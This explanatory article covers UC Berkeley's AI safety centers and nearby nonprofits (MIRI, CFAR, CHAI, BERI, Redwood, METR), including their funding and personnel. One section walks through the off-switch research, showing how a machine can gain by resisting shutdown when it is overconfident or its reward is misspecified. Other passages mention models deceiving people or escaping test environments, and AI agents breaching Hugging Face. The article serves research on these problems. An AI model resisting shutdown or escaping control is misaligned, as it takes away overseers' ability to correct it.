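# UC Berkeley and the independent AI safety organizations around it

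## The university, MIRI and CFAR up to 2018

Berkeley, California, has two overlapping groups working on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). One is at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly in computer science. The other works for independent nonprofits in the city, the oldest of which is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People from the two groups have attended the same workshops, taken jobs in each other's organizations and received some of their funding from the same donors, but the university and the nonprofits are run independently of each other.

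Much of the work concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. A designer has to give a system a measurable goal, and a capable system may meet it in a way nobody wanted. For example, a program meant to play a computer game well may exploit a bug to raise its score. Many of the researchers took up the problem because they regard badly aligned AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Early usage of the term was narrower. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), which MIRI published under its old name, applies it only to the total destruction of the species, so a disaster that killed 99% of people would not count.

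### A university center and a public charity

A university employs the staff of its research centers, holds their grants and sets the rules for hiring and spending. At UC Berkeley, the professor who directs a center chooses its research but answers to the campus administration, which answers to the Regents, the board that governs the University of California.

A public charity is a US organization that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, is funded by donations and has its own board. The board appoints the director, and the charity pays its staff from its own account and files a public tax return every year. Donors can stop giving and the tax authorities can withdraw the exemption, but no university dean or department can tell a charity what to study.

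MIRI's leaders valued this freedom highly. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* they complained that universities load some of the world's best researchers with teaching, grant writing and committee service, and said that an independent institute could spare its people most of that work. At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, four in operations and one in research, and it defended the ratio on these grounds. But it lacked the standing of a university center, which has professors, doctoral students and a famous name from its first day.

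### How MIRI came to Berkeley

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, its first aim was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had realized that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

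MIRI moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology by outside compilers. The date of its arrival in Berkeley is less certain. Around the end of 2010, a would-be visitor posted a question titled *Where in the world is the SIAI house* on LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, asking whether the institute's house for visiting fellows had moved from Santa Clara to Berkeley. That is weak evidence, but the institute certainly had its headquarters in Berkeley by November 2012.

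MIRI at first did more outreach than research. It ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology, until it sold it to Singularity University in December 2012. It took its present name in January 2013. That April, MIRI (2013) explained that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of what it then called "Friendly AI". Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had recently increased its own outreach, and a new center at Cambridge was starting to do the same, both with more prestige than MIRI. Strategy research was hard to hire for, because few people knew enough to do it, and academics tended to ignore it as speculative. A well-defined mathematical problem avoided these drawbacks, since a mathematician could enjoy working on it without having any view about AI risk. Within hours of posting a draft of one result, MIRI had comments from Timothy Gowers,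 a Fields medalist.

That result came from a week-long workshop in Berkeley in November 2012, attended by Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They were working on the "Löbian obstacle". A consistent system that reasons by formal proof cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so it has trouble justifying building a successor that reasons the same way. Alfred Tarski had proved a related theorem, that no sufficiently rich formal language can define truth for its own sentences. The four found a partial way around Tarski's theorem by letting a system assign probabilities to its statements instead.

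That week went well and became the model for later workshops, of which MIRI held five in 2013. At the end of June, MIRI took over a floor at 2030 Addison Street, two blocks from campus. MIRI (2013) expected the location to help it get to know Berkeley's professors and students, and noted that the university ranked first in the world in mathematical logic. But of the 35 researchers who attended the workshops in 2013, 15 had a doctorate and only three held a faculty post of assistant professor or higher at any university.

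One Berkeley professor, Stuart Russell, did know of the institute. The 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, mentions Friendly AI and cites Yudkowsky. By 2014, MIRI counted Russell among the people it could leave most public outreach to, according to *Our mid-2014 strategic plan*.

### CFAR and the early participants

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills in workshops, came out of the same office. The Singularity Institute had planned since 2011 to move its rationality training into a separate organization, and MIRI (2012) reported in its July 2012 newsletter that CFAR had received its own 501(c)(3) status. CFAR lists Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as its founders. At first it still shared the Addison Street floor with MIRI, which was still calling it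 a "child organization" in July 2013.

Critch is also one of four people who link the early workshops to the university. MIRI's *Research Workshops* gives a roster for most of the events from 2012 to 2018, usually with affiliations.

| Participant | Affiliation on MIRI's rosters |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley from November 2012 to August 2016; OpenAI in November 2017 |
| Andrew Critch | "PhD, UC Berkeley" in April and July 2013; MIRI in August and November 2016; UC Berkeley in November 2017 |
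| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | UC Berkeley in August and November 2016; MIRI in November 2017 |
| Sam Eisenstat | Twitter in May 2015; UC Berkeley in August and November 2016; Google in March 2017; MIRI in November 2017 |

The rosters list affiliations but not academic status, so they don't settle whether the members of this group were Berkeley graduate students, as people often describe them. Critch's entry suggests that he had finished or nearly finished his doctorate by spring 2013. The other three were most likely graduate students, since MIRI described its 2013 participants as largely graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. The evidence is firmer that Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat moved from a Berkeley affiliation to MIRI within about a year, while Critch moved from MIRI to Berkeley.

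Other people from Berkeley also attended workshops. Qiaochu Yuan went to three in 2013 and 2014, and Nick Hay, who had worked with Yudkowsky in the summer of 2006, went to one in 2015.

### The colloquium and the seminar of 2016

UC Berkeley faculty began taking part in MIRI's events in 2016. From May 27 to June 17, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, a free program of talks and weekend workshops at MIRI's office. The schedule lists Russell as the first speaker, on the need to reorient the whole field of AI towards "provably beneficial systems". Two other speakers had UC Berkeley affiliations: Christiano, who spoke on June 2, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who spoke on June 8 about machines that let people switch them off. For the week on robustness, the organizers listed "corrigibility" as a topic under the names of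 Russell and Patrick LaVictoire, a MIRI researcher.

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 20 attendees at three of the four weekend workshops and 14 at the other, with UC Berkeley among the institutions represented at all four.

That autumn MIRI ran a Thursday evening seminar, with free dinner, for graduate students and above in mathematics, statistics, computer science and logic. MIRI said it hoped to find collaborators and "identify potential future hires". Critch opened the series on September 15 with a new algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Two weeks later Benson-Tilsen, still under a UC Berkeley affiliation, led a working session on the same result. In October LaVictoire spoke about machines with an incentive to avoid shutdown, and Jessica Taylor spoke about ways to keep a system from pursuing an imperfect goal too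 hard. The program shows that MIRI was recruiting at the edge of campus, but not how many students came or whether any took a job as a result.

### The launch of CHAI

In August 2016 the university got its own alignment center, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), headed by Russell. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy was a large grantmaker, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. CHAI was not a separate legal entity, and the recipient was the University of California, Berkeley.

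Open Philanthropy funded the center mainly to build the field of AI safety. It expected the center to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps move their careers into it, and to give those already committed more time for it. It also hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would secure the subject's place within mainstream machine learning. Russell was another reason, because Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks that concerned it.

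The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, less than Russell wanted. He estimated the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had other money for his own research, including roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it was already allocated. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding, so CHAI probably would not have opened in 2016 without the grant. Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical advisors.

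Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the center's research plan as training AI systems to work out what a person really wants, instead of relying only on a goal that programmers fix at the start. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's goals from the person's behavior. Russell and his colleagues had just published a cooperative version (CIRL). In CIRL, the person and the robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it along the way.

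CHAI's founding list of investigators and collaborators includes nobody from MIRI, but two people on it, Bart Selman of Cornell and Michael Wellman of Michigan, had given talks in MIRI's office that May and June, as had Russell. Hadfield-Menell, Christiano and Daniel Filan, all with UC Berkeley affiliations, were among the eleven participants at a MIRI workshop on machine learning on August 26–28, the weekend before the university's August 29 announcement. The two groups clearly knew each other well, but none of this shows that MIRI was involved in the grant. Open Philanthropy describes direct discussions with Russell over some time.

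Open Philanthropy soon funded both CHAI and MIRI. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) announced a three-year, $3.75 million grant from Open Philanthropy. At $1.25 million a year, it provided slightly more annually than CHAI's founding grant.

### Critch's move and the two workshops

Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch both CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that gives research groups operational help. MIRI announced in its *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) that he had accepted a position as CHAI's first research scientist and would continue to work with and advise the MIRI team. His CV, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, lists him at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and at CHAI from 2017. The roster for November 2017 already lists him under UC Berkeley, so he may well have been working there before he took the formal post.

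MIRI held two workshops under the title "Approaches in AI Alignment", and it would be easy to take both for joint events with CHAI. Only the second was. The first, on November 18–19, 2017, dealt with the overlap between MIRI's research agenda and that of Christiano, by then at OpenAI. Ten people took part:

- from MIRI, Benson-Tilsen, Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant
- from elsewhere, Christiano, Critch, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Stanford, and the independent researchers Wei Dai and Jessica Taylor

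Critch was the only one with a Berkeley affiliation, and neither MIRI's newsletter nor its workshop page credits CHAI with a part in it.

The second, on July 20–22, 2018, brought together the two organizations' research interns. CHAI (2018) and MIRI posted the same roster: Jordan Alexander, Lawrence Chan, James Drain, Aaron Tucker and Alex Turner for CHAI; Alex Appel, Daniel Demski, Evan Hubinger, Linda Linsefors, Alex Mennen, David Simmons and Alex Zhu for MIRI; and Alex Gunning, unaffiliated. Chan had attended a MIRI workshop in April 2017 as a student or researcher from the University of Pennsylvania, and returned fifteen months later as a CHAI intern. MIRI had hoped its workshops would open this sort of path, though Chan's led to the university.

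### The argument over the off switch

Shared rooms and rosters show that people met. The clearest example of them exchanging ideas is a series of papers on whether a machine will let people switch it off.

A machine that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if switched off, so it has an incentive to stop people from switching it off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI, with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, described this problem in "Corrigibility" (2015). A corrigible system does not resist being corrected or switched off.

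A machine can be rewarded for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the reward has to equal what it expects from carrying on. If it expects 100 points from carrying on and only 50 from shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 150, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by alarming them. Soares and his colleagues studied a correction term that keeps the two rewards equal in every situation, so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown. But an indifferent machine has no reason to keep the button working, or to put one in any new machine it builds. The researchers found no proposal that met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

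Hadfield-Menell presented a different approach to shutdown at MIRI's office in June 2016. He published it that November (a date from Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*) as "The Off-Switch Game", with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. Instead of tuning a reward for shutdown, they made the robot unsure of its goal. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and leave the human free to press the switch. The action's true value to the human is U, for which the robot has only probabilities.

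Take an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring to a human who always chooses rightly yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it is bad.

The robot gains 4 by letting the human control the switch. In general, deferring to a perfectly rational human yields the expected value of the larger of U and 0, which is never less than either 0 or the expected value of U. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

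But real people make mistakes, so suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is now worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only while e is below 0.4. In general, if the robot gives the good outcome a probability p of at least one half, deferring is better only when e is smaller than 1 − p, the probability that the robot would be wrong to go ahead. At p = 0.99, the human's error rate must be under 1%, so the robot's incentive to defer fades as it grows more confident. Hadfield-Menell described the limiting case in his colloquium abstract, writing that a robot with no uncertainty about human preferences will be incorrigible or useless if the human is even slightly suboptimal.

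The robot computes the value of deferring from a programmer-written model of rewards and of the human. In "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2017), Ryan Carey, who had joined MIRI as an assistant research fellow in 2016, used small decision problems to show that an error in the reward function can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

In the same example, suppose the action is really worth −10 because of a side effect that the programmers forgot to represent, but the robot is certain that it is worth +10. The robot then calculates that deferring can only lose points, and it treats any move towards the switch as a human error. Or suppose the reward model is right and the human never errs, but the robot puts the human's error rate at 45%. It then values deferring at 1.5 and acting at 2, so it acts. This is a problem because people most need an off switch when they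 have built the machine wrongly. Carey wanted systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works as designed. He conceded that simple ways of achieving this also ran into difficulties.

The nearest thing to a reply from CHAI had come out a few months earlier, in May 2017. In "Should Robots be Obedient?", Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can do better for them than one that follows orders exactly. They also examined how that advantage shrinks when the robot is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are. They suggested that robots might learn to detect such errors in their own models, and should lean towards obedience. This would help in some of the cases that worried Carey, but it would not give him the guarantee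 he wanted, because programmers can get the detector wrong too.

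## How BERI supports CHAI and other university groups, 2017 to 2026

While the off-switch papers were coming out, Andrew Critch was setting up BERI to help researchers deal with university bureaucracy. Every hire and purchase has to go through campus procedures, so even a professor with a large grant can have trouble spending it. If a research group wants an assistant for one month, starting in two days, the paperwork may take longer than the job. Paying a contractor abroad, or a supplier the university doesn't deal with, can be just as difficult.

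BERI became a legal entity in February 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. That July, Open Philanthropy gave it $403,890, mostly to support CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) explains that the grant went to BERI because academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI had already helped CHAI with web development and event coordination, and the grant would let it hire people such as research engineers, software developers or illustrators.

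CHAI had five staff of its own, alongside nine faculty investigators, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and many undergraduates and interns, according to *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022).

### How a collaboration works

BERI calls its standing arrangement with a research group a collaboration. It works in four steps:

1. A donor gives money to BERI, either for its work in general or to help a particular lab.
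2. A research group or a single academic applies to BERI and, once accepted, can ask for specific things.
3. BERI hires the person or buys the item in its own name.
4. The lab gets the person's work or the use of the item, and pays nothing.

So the donor's agreement and the worker's or supplier's contract are both with BERI, and the university need not be a party to either. Open Philanthropy once called CHAI one of BERI's "clients" (the quotation marks are Open Philanthropy's), but CHAI doesn't pay for the service.

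Many of the requests are small. *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, by BERI staff members elizabethcooper and sawyer (2023), lists equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel and the hiring of experts. In October 2024, BERI's deputy director reported spending 35% of the past year's working time on this kind of direct support, including check-in calls, hiring rounds and payments.

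In 2026, BERI advertised a typical position, a part-time assistant to help Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics laboratory at Princeton with operations, publications and outreach. The job paid $35 to $50 an hour for ten hours a week over an initial six months, or $9,100 to $13,000 in total. BERI would be the employer, and any extension would depend on raising more money. This arrangement gets the laboratory help quickly but gives the assistant much less security than a permanent university post would.

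### Open Philanthropy's grants for CHAI

Open Philanthropy made five grants to BERI for its work with CHAI, worth $2,985,050 in all.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time employees for CHAI, and BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning research engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI, and two years of support for CHAI |
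| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster, other computing and a part-time system administrator |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Research stipends, software and computing for interns, over two years |

The engineers were meant to fill a need raised within the university. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2019), Open Philanthropy had talked to various professors and students and concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. The November 2019 grant, which Open Philanthropy spread over two years, continued that work.

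These sums are much smaller than what Open Philanthropy gave the university directly. After the founding grant of 2016, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2019) records another $200,000 in November 2019 for graduate student and postdoc research. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2021) lists the main renewal, made in January 2021, as $11,955,246 over five years, a figure that Open Philanthropy updated in April 2024. The three direct grants total about $17.7 million, almost six times as much as the five grants to BERI. Slightly less than the full BERI amount reached CHAI, because part of the 2017 grant paid for BERI's own core staff. The five-year renewal ran out around the start of 2026, and there is no sign so far of another.

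Like Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute used this route. Its *2023 Grants* (2023) includes support for BERI's collaboration with CHAI.

The largest of the five grants was for computing. Open Philanthropy said BERI would use it to help set up an in-house cluster for CHAI and hire someone part-time to help manage it. A month later, in March 2022, Open Philanthropy funded a second cluster through another outside organization, Hofvarpnir Studios. According to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios* (2022), the organization received $1,443,540 over three years to build and maintain the cluster for the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, another Berkeley professor, and CHAI's researchers would also use it.

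But in May 2025 the money for Steinhardt's computing went directly to the university. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2025) records $2,587,634 over three years, more than either of the earlier cluster grants. So the university can evidently accept and spend a large gift for computing, at least now, which weakens the idea that labs need an outside charity for big purchases. BERI's advantage is probably greatest for small, urgent or unusual purchases.

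Funding for Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab at Berkeley, which studies how AI agents can work with and around people, fits this pattern. The lab received a $775,000 gift through the university in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley*. Open Philanthropy supported the same work with a separate $59,400 grant to BERI.

### Grants to MIRI and CFAR, and the FTX money

For its first two years or so, BERI was also a grantmaker, and this tied it to the independent organizations as closely as to the university. It announced its grants program in September 2017 with $100,000 each for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. In December it gave MIRI another $100,000. CFAR, which Critch had co-founded, did better:

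- $100,000 in December 2017
- $800,000 in January 2018 for general support, intended to help it buy a permanent venue
- $100,000 in February or March 2018 for work on LessWrong 2.0, the rebuilt version of the community blog

Most of the money probably came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave about $5 million to the grants program in December 2017. Timelines Wiki also records that CFAR's Anna Salamon joined BERI as a volunteer in April 2018 to manage a new project for the Bay Area's existential-risk community.

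BERI, a charity founded by former MIRI researcher Critch, gave money to MIRI and to a center he had helped to start. These ties don't show that the grants were poor or that Critch decided them alone. In January 2018, BERI's organizers incorporated a separate BERI Support Fund to add oversight of the grantmaking. In August 2019, BERI announced that it was handing off Tallinn's grantmaking, and services to university groups became its main business.

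Tallinn remained BERI's largest named donor. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $5 million from other funders, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. These totals include both general support and money for collaborations.

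The same list includes $100,000 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its estate then tried to recover money from recipients. On February 12, 2024, BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. BERI may have returned more than $100,000, since it could have received more FTX money between July and November 2022.

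### Standards work at CLTC

BERI has mostly given CHAI technical or administrative help, but at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), another UC Berkeley center, a BERI staff member led part of the research.

Anthony Barrett's title slide for *Future Proof?* (Barrett, 2023), a talk in October 2023, listed him as both a visiting scholar in CLTC's AI Security Initiative and a senior policy analyst at BERI. Barrett presented a draft "profile" for managing the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. A profile adapts a general standard to one kind of system. This one, which Barrett described as UC Berkeley's, builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

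The draft was written mainly for the companies that develop such models. It would have them:

- set limits in advance on how much risk they will accept
- identify foreseeable uses and misuses, such as help with making biological or chemical weapons
- work out whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for example by deceiving people or by escaping a test environment and copying itself to another computer
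- have "red teams" attack the model to find dangerous abilities and weak points
- reduce the risks throughout the model's life, with measures such as outside audits and release in stages
- report the risks they find to regulators, users and others

A developer would review all of this at each major decision about whether to continue building or releasing the model. This is the most demanding part, because it connects the paperwork to a decision to stop.

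Barrett's team took comments from more than 70 people, published two full drafts and tested the guidance on four models (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2). He acknowledged that good practice in the field was still young and that nobody had effective ways to check some of the properties the guidance covers, such as whether people can interpret what a model is doing. He suggested that developers record these gaps as known risks and avoid relying on safeguards that depend on those properties. Openly released models also posed a problem, because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Barrett wanted governments to make developers of such systems follow suitable standards, though he noted that the views in the talk were his own.

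Open Philanthropy funded the standards work both inside the university, through CLTC, and outside it, through BERI. In July 2021 it gave CLTC $25,000 and made a companion grant to BERI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*. It gave BERI another $210,000 for AI standards in April 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the next grant to February 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2024) describes it as $713,000 to BERI for risk-management frameworks and the analysis of AI standards, with an additional grant to CLTC for related work.

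### Outside pay and university oversight

It is reasonable to ask who supervises the work when an outside charity pays someone to write guidance published under a university's name, or when BERI employs an engineer whom a professor directs.

Both institutions have rules on conflicts of interest. At the University of California, campus committees review researchers' personal interests in outside organizations and their commitments to them. The aim, according to the university's *Conflict of interest*, is to protect researchers' objectivity, or the appearance of it, when they do research, mentor students and report results. BERI has a conflict-of-interest policy in its bylaws and a code of conduct for all employees and contractors. BERI's *Transparency* links to its tax filings and to audited accounts for most years, and offers an outside mediator for anonymous complaints. BERI names donors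 only if they agree, so an outsider can't always tell who is paying for a position.

Neither set of rules clearly fits the BERI engineer in a campus lab. The university's review covers researchers with outside interests, and an outside contractor may not count as one of its researchers. A charity's conflict-of-interest policy usually covers its own directors and officers, and rarely addresses how a professor supervises a lab. Barrett's case is easier, because he had a campus appointment and disclosed both posts. Critch's case is the kind the committees are meant to review, because he founded BERI and then took a research post at CHAI, the main center BERI was helping. It is unclear whether a committee reviewed it.

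If the worry is that donors will steer the research, BERI makes only a small difference at CHAI. Open Philanthropy gave nearly six times as much to the center directly, and any influence that came with that money would exist without BERI.

The stronger worry is about campus hiring and purchasing rules, which are slow partly because they require checks such as competitive bids and formal job searches. Avoiding the delay can mean avoiding the checks too. BERI's audits and code of conduct replace some of these checks but leave a gap. The gap isn't evidence that anyone has exploited it or that any research has suffered.

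### What the labs said about BERI

In January 2022 BERI tried to find out whether its help made a difference. It sent an anonymous survey to 58 people, with at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and got 28 replies. On average, the respondents said that:

- 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise
- 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time or effort
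- 1% became slower or more difficult because of BERI

The comments were mostly positive. One respondent doubted whether they could have set up their organization without BERI, and another described simple help with processes that are "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Among the few complaints, one person said that BERI's advice was usually, but not always, good. Another had to move a project elsewhere because it no longer qualified for BERI's help after they left an organization.

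These results are encouraging but weak evidence of how much BERI achieved. The respondents were receiving a free service and had reason to want it to continue. They also had to guess what would have happened without it, which is hard even for someone with no stake in the answer. BERI had chosen mostly people it had helped recently, and those who valued the help most may have been the most likely to reply. If the 30 people who didn't answer had all said that none of their projects depended on BERI, the 35% would fall to about 17%. That assumption is pessimistic, but the survey can't rule it out.

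BERI itself noted another problem with the survey: it averaged people's percentages without weighting them by how many projects each person had. Suppose one lab had 20 projects, 2 of which depended on BERI, and another had 2 projects that both did. The average of 10% and 100% is 55%, but only 4 of the 22 projects, or 18%, depended on BERI. The true figure could also be higher than the survey's if the labs with the most projects relied on BERI the most.

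The 1% figure is even less reliable. Only 23 people answered that question, and 22 of them said BERI had hindered none of their projects. The other said 20%, so the whole figure comes from one person.

The survey does support the more limited claim that many BERI users found it saved them time, and that hardly any of those who answered found it a nuisance.

### Growth beyond Berkeley

In January 2020 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $150,000 to help it find new collaborations, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2020). By May BERI was inviting a wider range of university groups to apply, in sawyer's post *BERI seeking new collaborators* (2020). The number of groups then rose quickly, though BERI has not always counted the same thing.

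| Date | Number | What BERI counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 14 | University collaborations |
| July 2022 | 22 | Research groups |
| January 2024 | 37 | University groups |
| April 2026 | More than 115 | Active collaborations, in 15 countries |

The first three figures are roughly comparable. BERI took on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year, and Open Philanthropy gave it $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 intake. The jump to 115 is harder to interpret, because by then BERI also provided fiscal sponsorship, which means receiving and managing money for projects that have no legal entity of their own. Its 2026 home page lists fellowship programs and policy initiatives alongside university labs among the projects it has supported, so the jump does not show that the number of university groups tripled in two years.

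The money figures have the same problem. BERI had provided more than $1 million of administrative and operational support by May 2020, and more than $6 million by July 2023. By 2026 it reported over $33 million in total "program spending" since 2017, a broader category that may well include the early grants to groups like CFAR. BERI also wrote that it "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025", which could mean money it received or money it paid out. BERI has clearly grown a great deal, but we can't calculate a growth rate from these figures.

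Some of BERI's growth came from supporting people who had left CHAI. Fisac, whose Princeton laboratory was hiring through BERI in 2026, is a CHAI alumnus. So is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the off-switch paper, who became an assistant professor at MIT in 2021. BERI also helps his Algorithmic Alignment Group there, and Open Philanthropy provided $30,000 over three years for that support.

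BERI's own team has stayed small. In July 2022 it advertised its first "core" job in three years, as everyone hired in the meantime had worked inside a particular research group. It went from one full-time core employee to two in 2023. The team is now fully remote, and BERI's postal address is in Covina, near Los Angeles. In 2026 BERI was looking for a new deputy director, a job it said would be five or six separate roles at a larger organization. It expected that person to be able to run the whole charity within one to two years.

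## Newer independent groups in Berkeley and their ties to the university, 2019 to 2026

BERI's core staff now work remotely, but several younger nonprofits have settled in Berkeley since 2019. In December 2025 the Guardian reported on 2150 Shattuck Avenue, an office building a short walk from campus where Redwood Research, METR and the AI Futures Project work. The university runs none of them, though some of the newer groups have founders, staff or advisers who came from it. Others are connected to it only by location.

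| Group | What it does | Known link to UC Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Technical research on AI safety | A joint paper with a Berkeley professor; a CHAI student once on staff |
| METR | Tests AI agents and reviews companies' safety claims | A CHAI alumnus on its board |
| FAR.AI | Research, events and a shared office | A CHAI alumnus as founder; CHAI's executive director as adviser |
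| Center for AI Safety | Research and public advocacy | Its director's doctorate |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts of AI development | Address only, as far as is known |
| Constellation | Shared office and fellowships | Address only, as far as is known |
| Lighthaven | Conference venue | Address only, as far as is known |

The Center for AI Safety doesn't even have the address, because its offices are across the bay in San Francisco.

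### The research groups

Redwood Research does technical research on developing AI safely and advises others on the subject. Its largest known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which made a first grant in 2021 and followed it with $10.7 million over 18 months. Coefficient gave another $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyze the breach.

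METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as Beth Barnes's project at the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's nonprofit. Christiano had attended MIRI's early workshops while at UC Berkeley. Emma Abele joined Barnes in March 2023 and helped turn the project into a separate organization, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. METR now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its managers and policy team. In September and October 2026, it published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5, written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident, and a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report.

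FAR.AI opened in July 2022. By December 2023 it had 12 full-time staff, and 40 people were using its Berkeley co-working space, FAR.Labs, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). Its staff has since grown to 43, 20 of them technical, according to *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*. FAR.AI also runs workshops for researchers and tests models for companies before release.

The Center for AI Safety is best known for organizing a one-sentence statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until people may lose control of them.

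Constellation and Lighthaven are places to work and meet. MIRI helped set up a shared workspace for Redwood and similar groups in 2021 or 2022, and Redwood ran Constellation in its early years. Constellation is now separate from Redwood and also offers the Astra Fellowship, a research training program. Lighthaven is a former hotel that Lightcone Infrastructure turned into a conference venue. Lightcone grew out of the team behind LessWrong 2.0, which BERI had supported through CFAR.

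### Who moved where

Adam Gleave connects the university to two of the nonprofits, FAR.AI and METR. He was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2017 to 2023, according to the center's *Our People*, so he started FAR.AI about a year before he finished. Russell supervised him, and an Open Philanthropy fellowship paid for his studies, as he recounts in Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. He also advises METR and sits on its board, according to METR's *Adam Gleave*.

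Lawrence Chan, the student who went from a MIRI workshop to a CHAI internship, became a doctoral student under Dragan and Russell, did research at Redwood and had joined METR by January 2023. He writes in his Alignment Forum profile that he left METR for a while and rejoined in August 2024. His newer LessWrong profile, under the name LawrenceC, lists his current employer as Cal OES, California's emergency services agency. CHAI still lists him at METR.

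Dan Hendrycks did his doctorate at Berkeley from 2018 to 2022 and now directs the Center for AI Safety. Buck Shlegeris moved from one nonprofit, MIRI, to another, Redwood, where he is chief executive.

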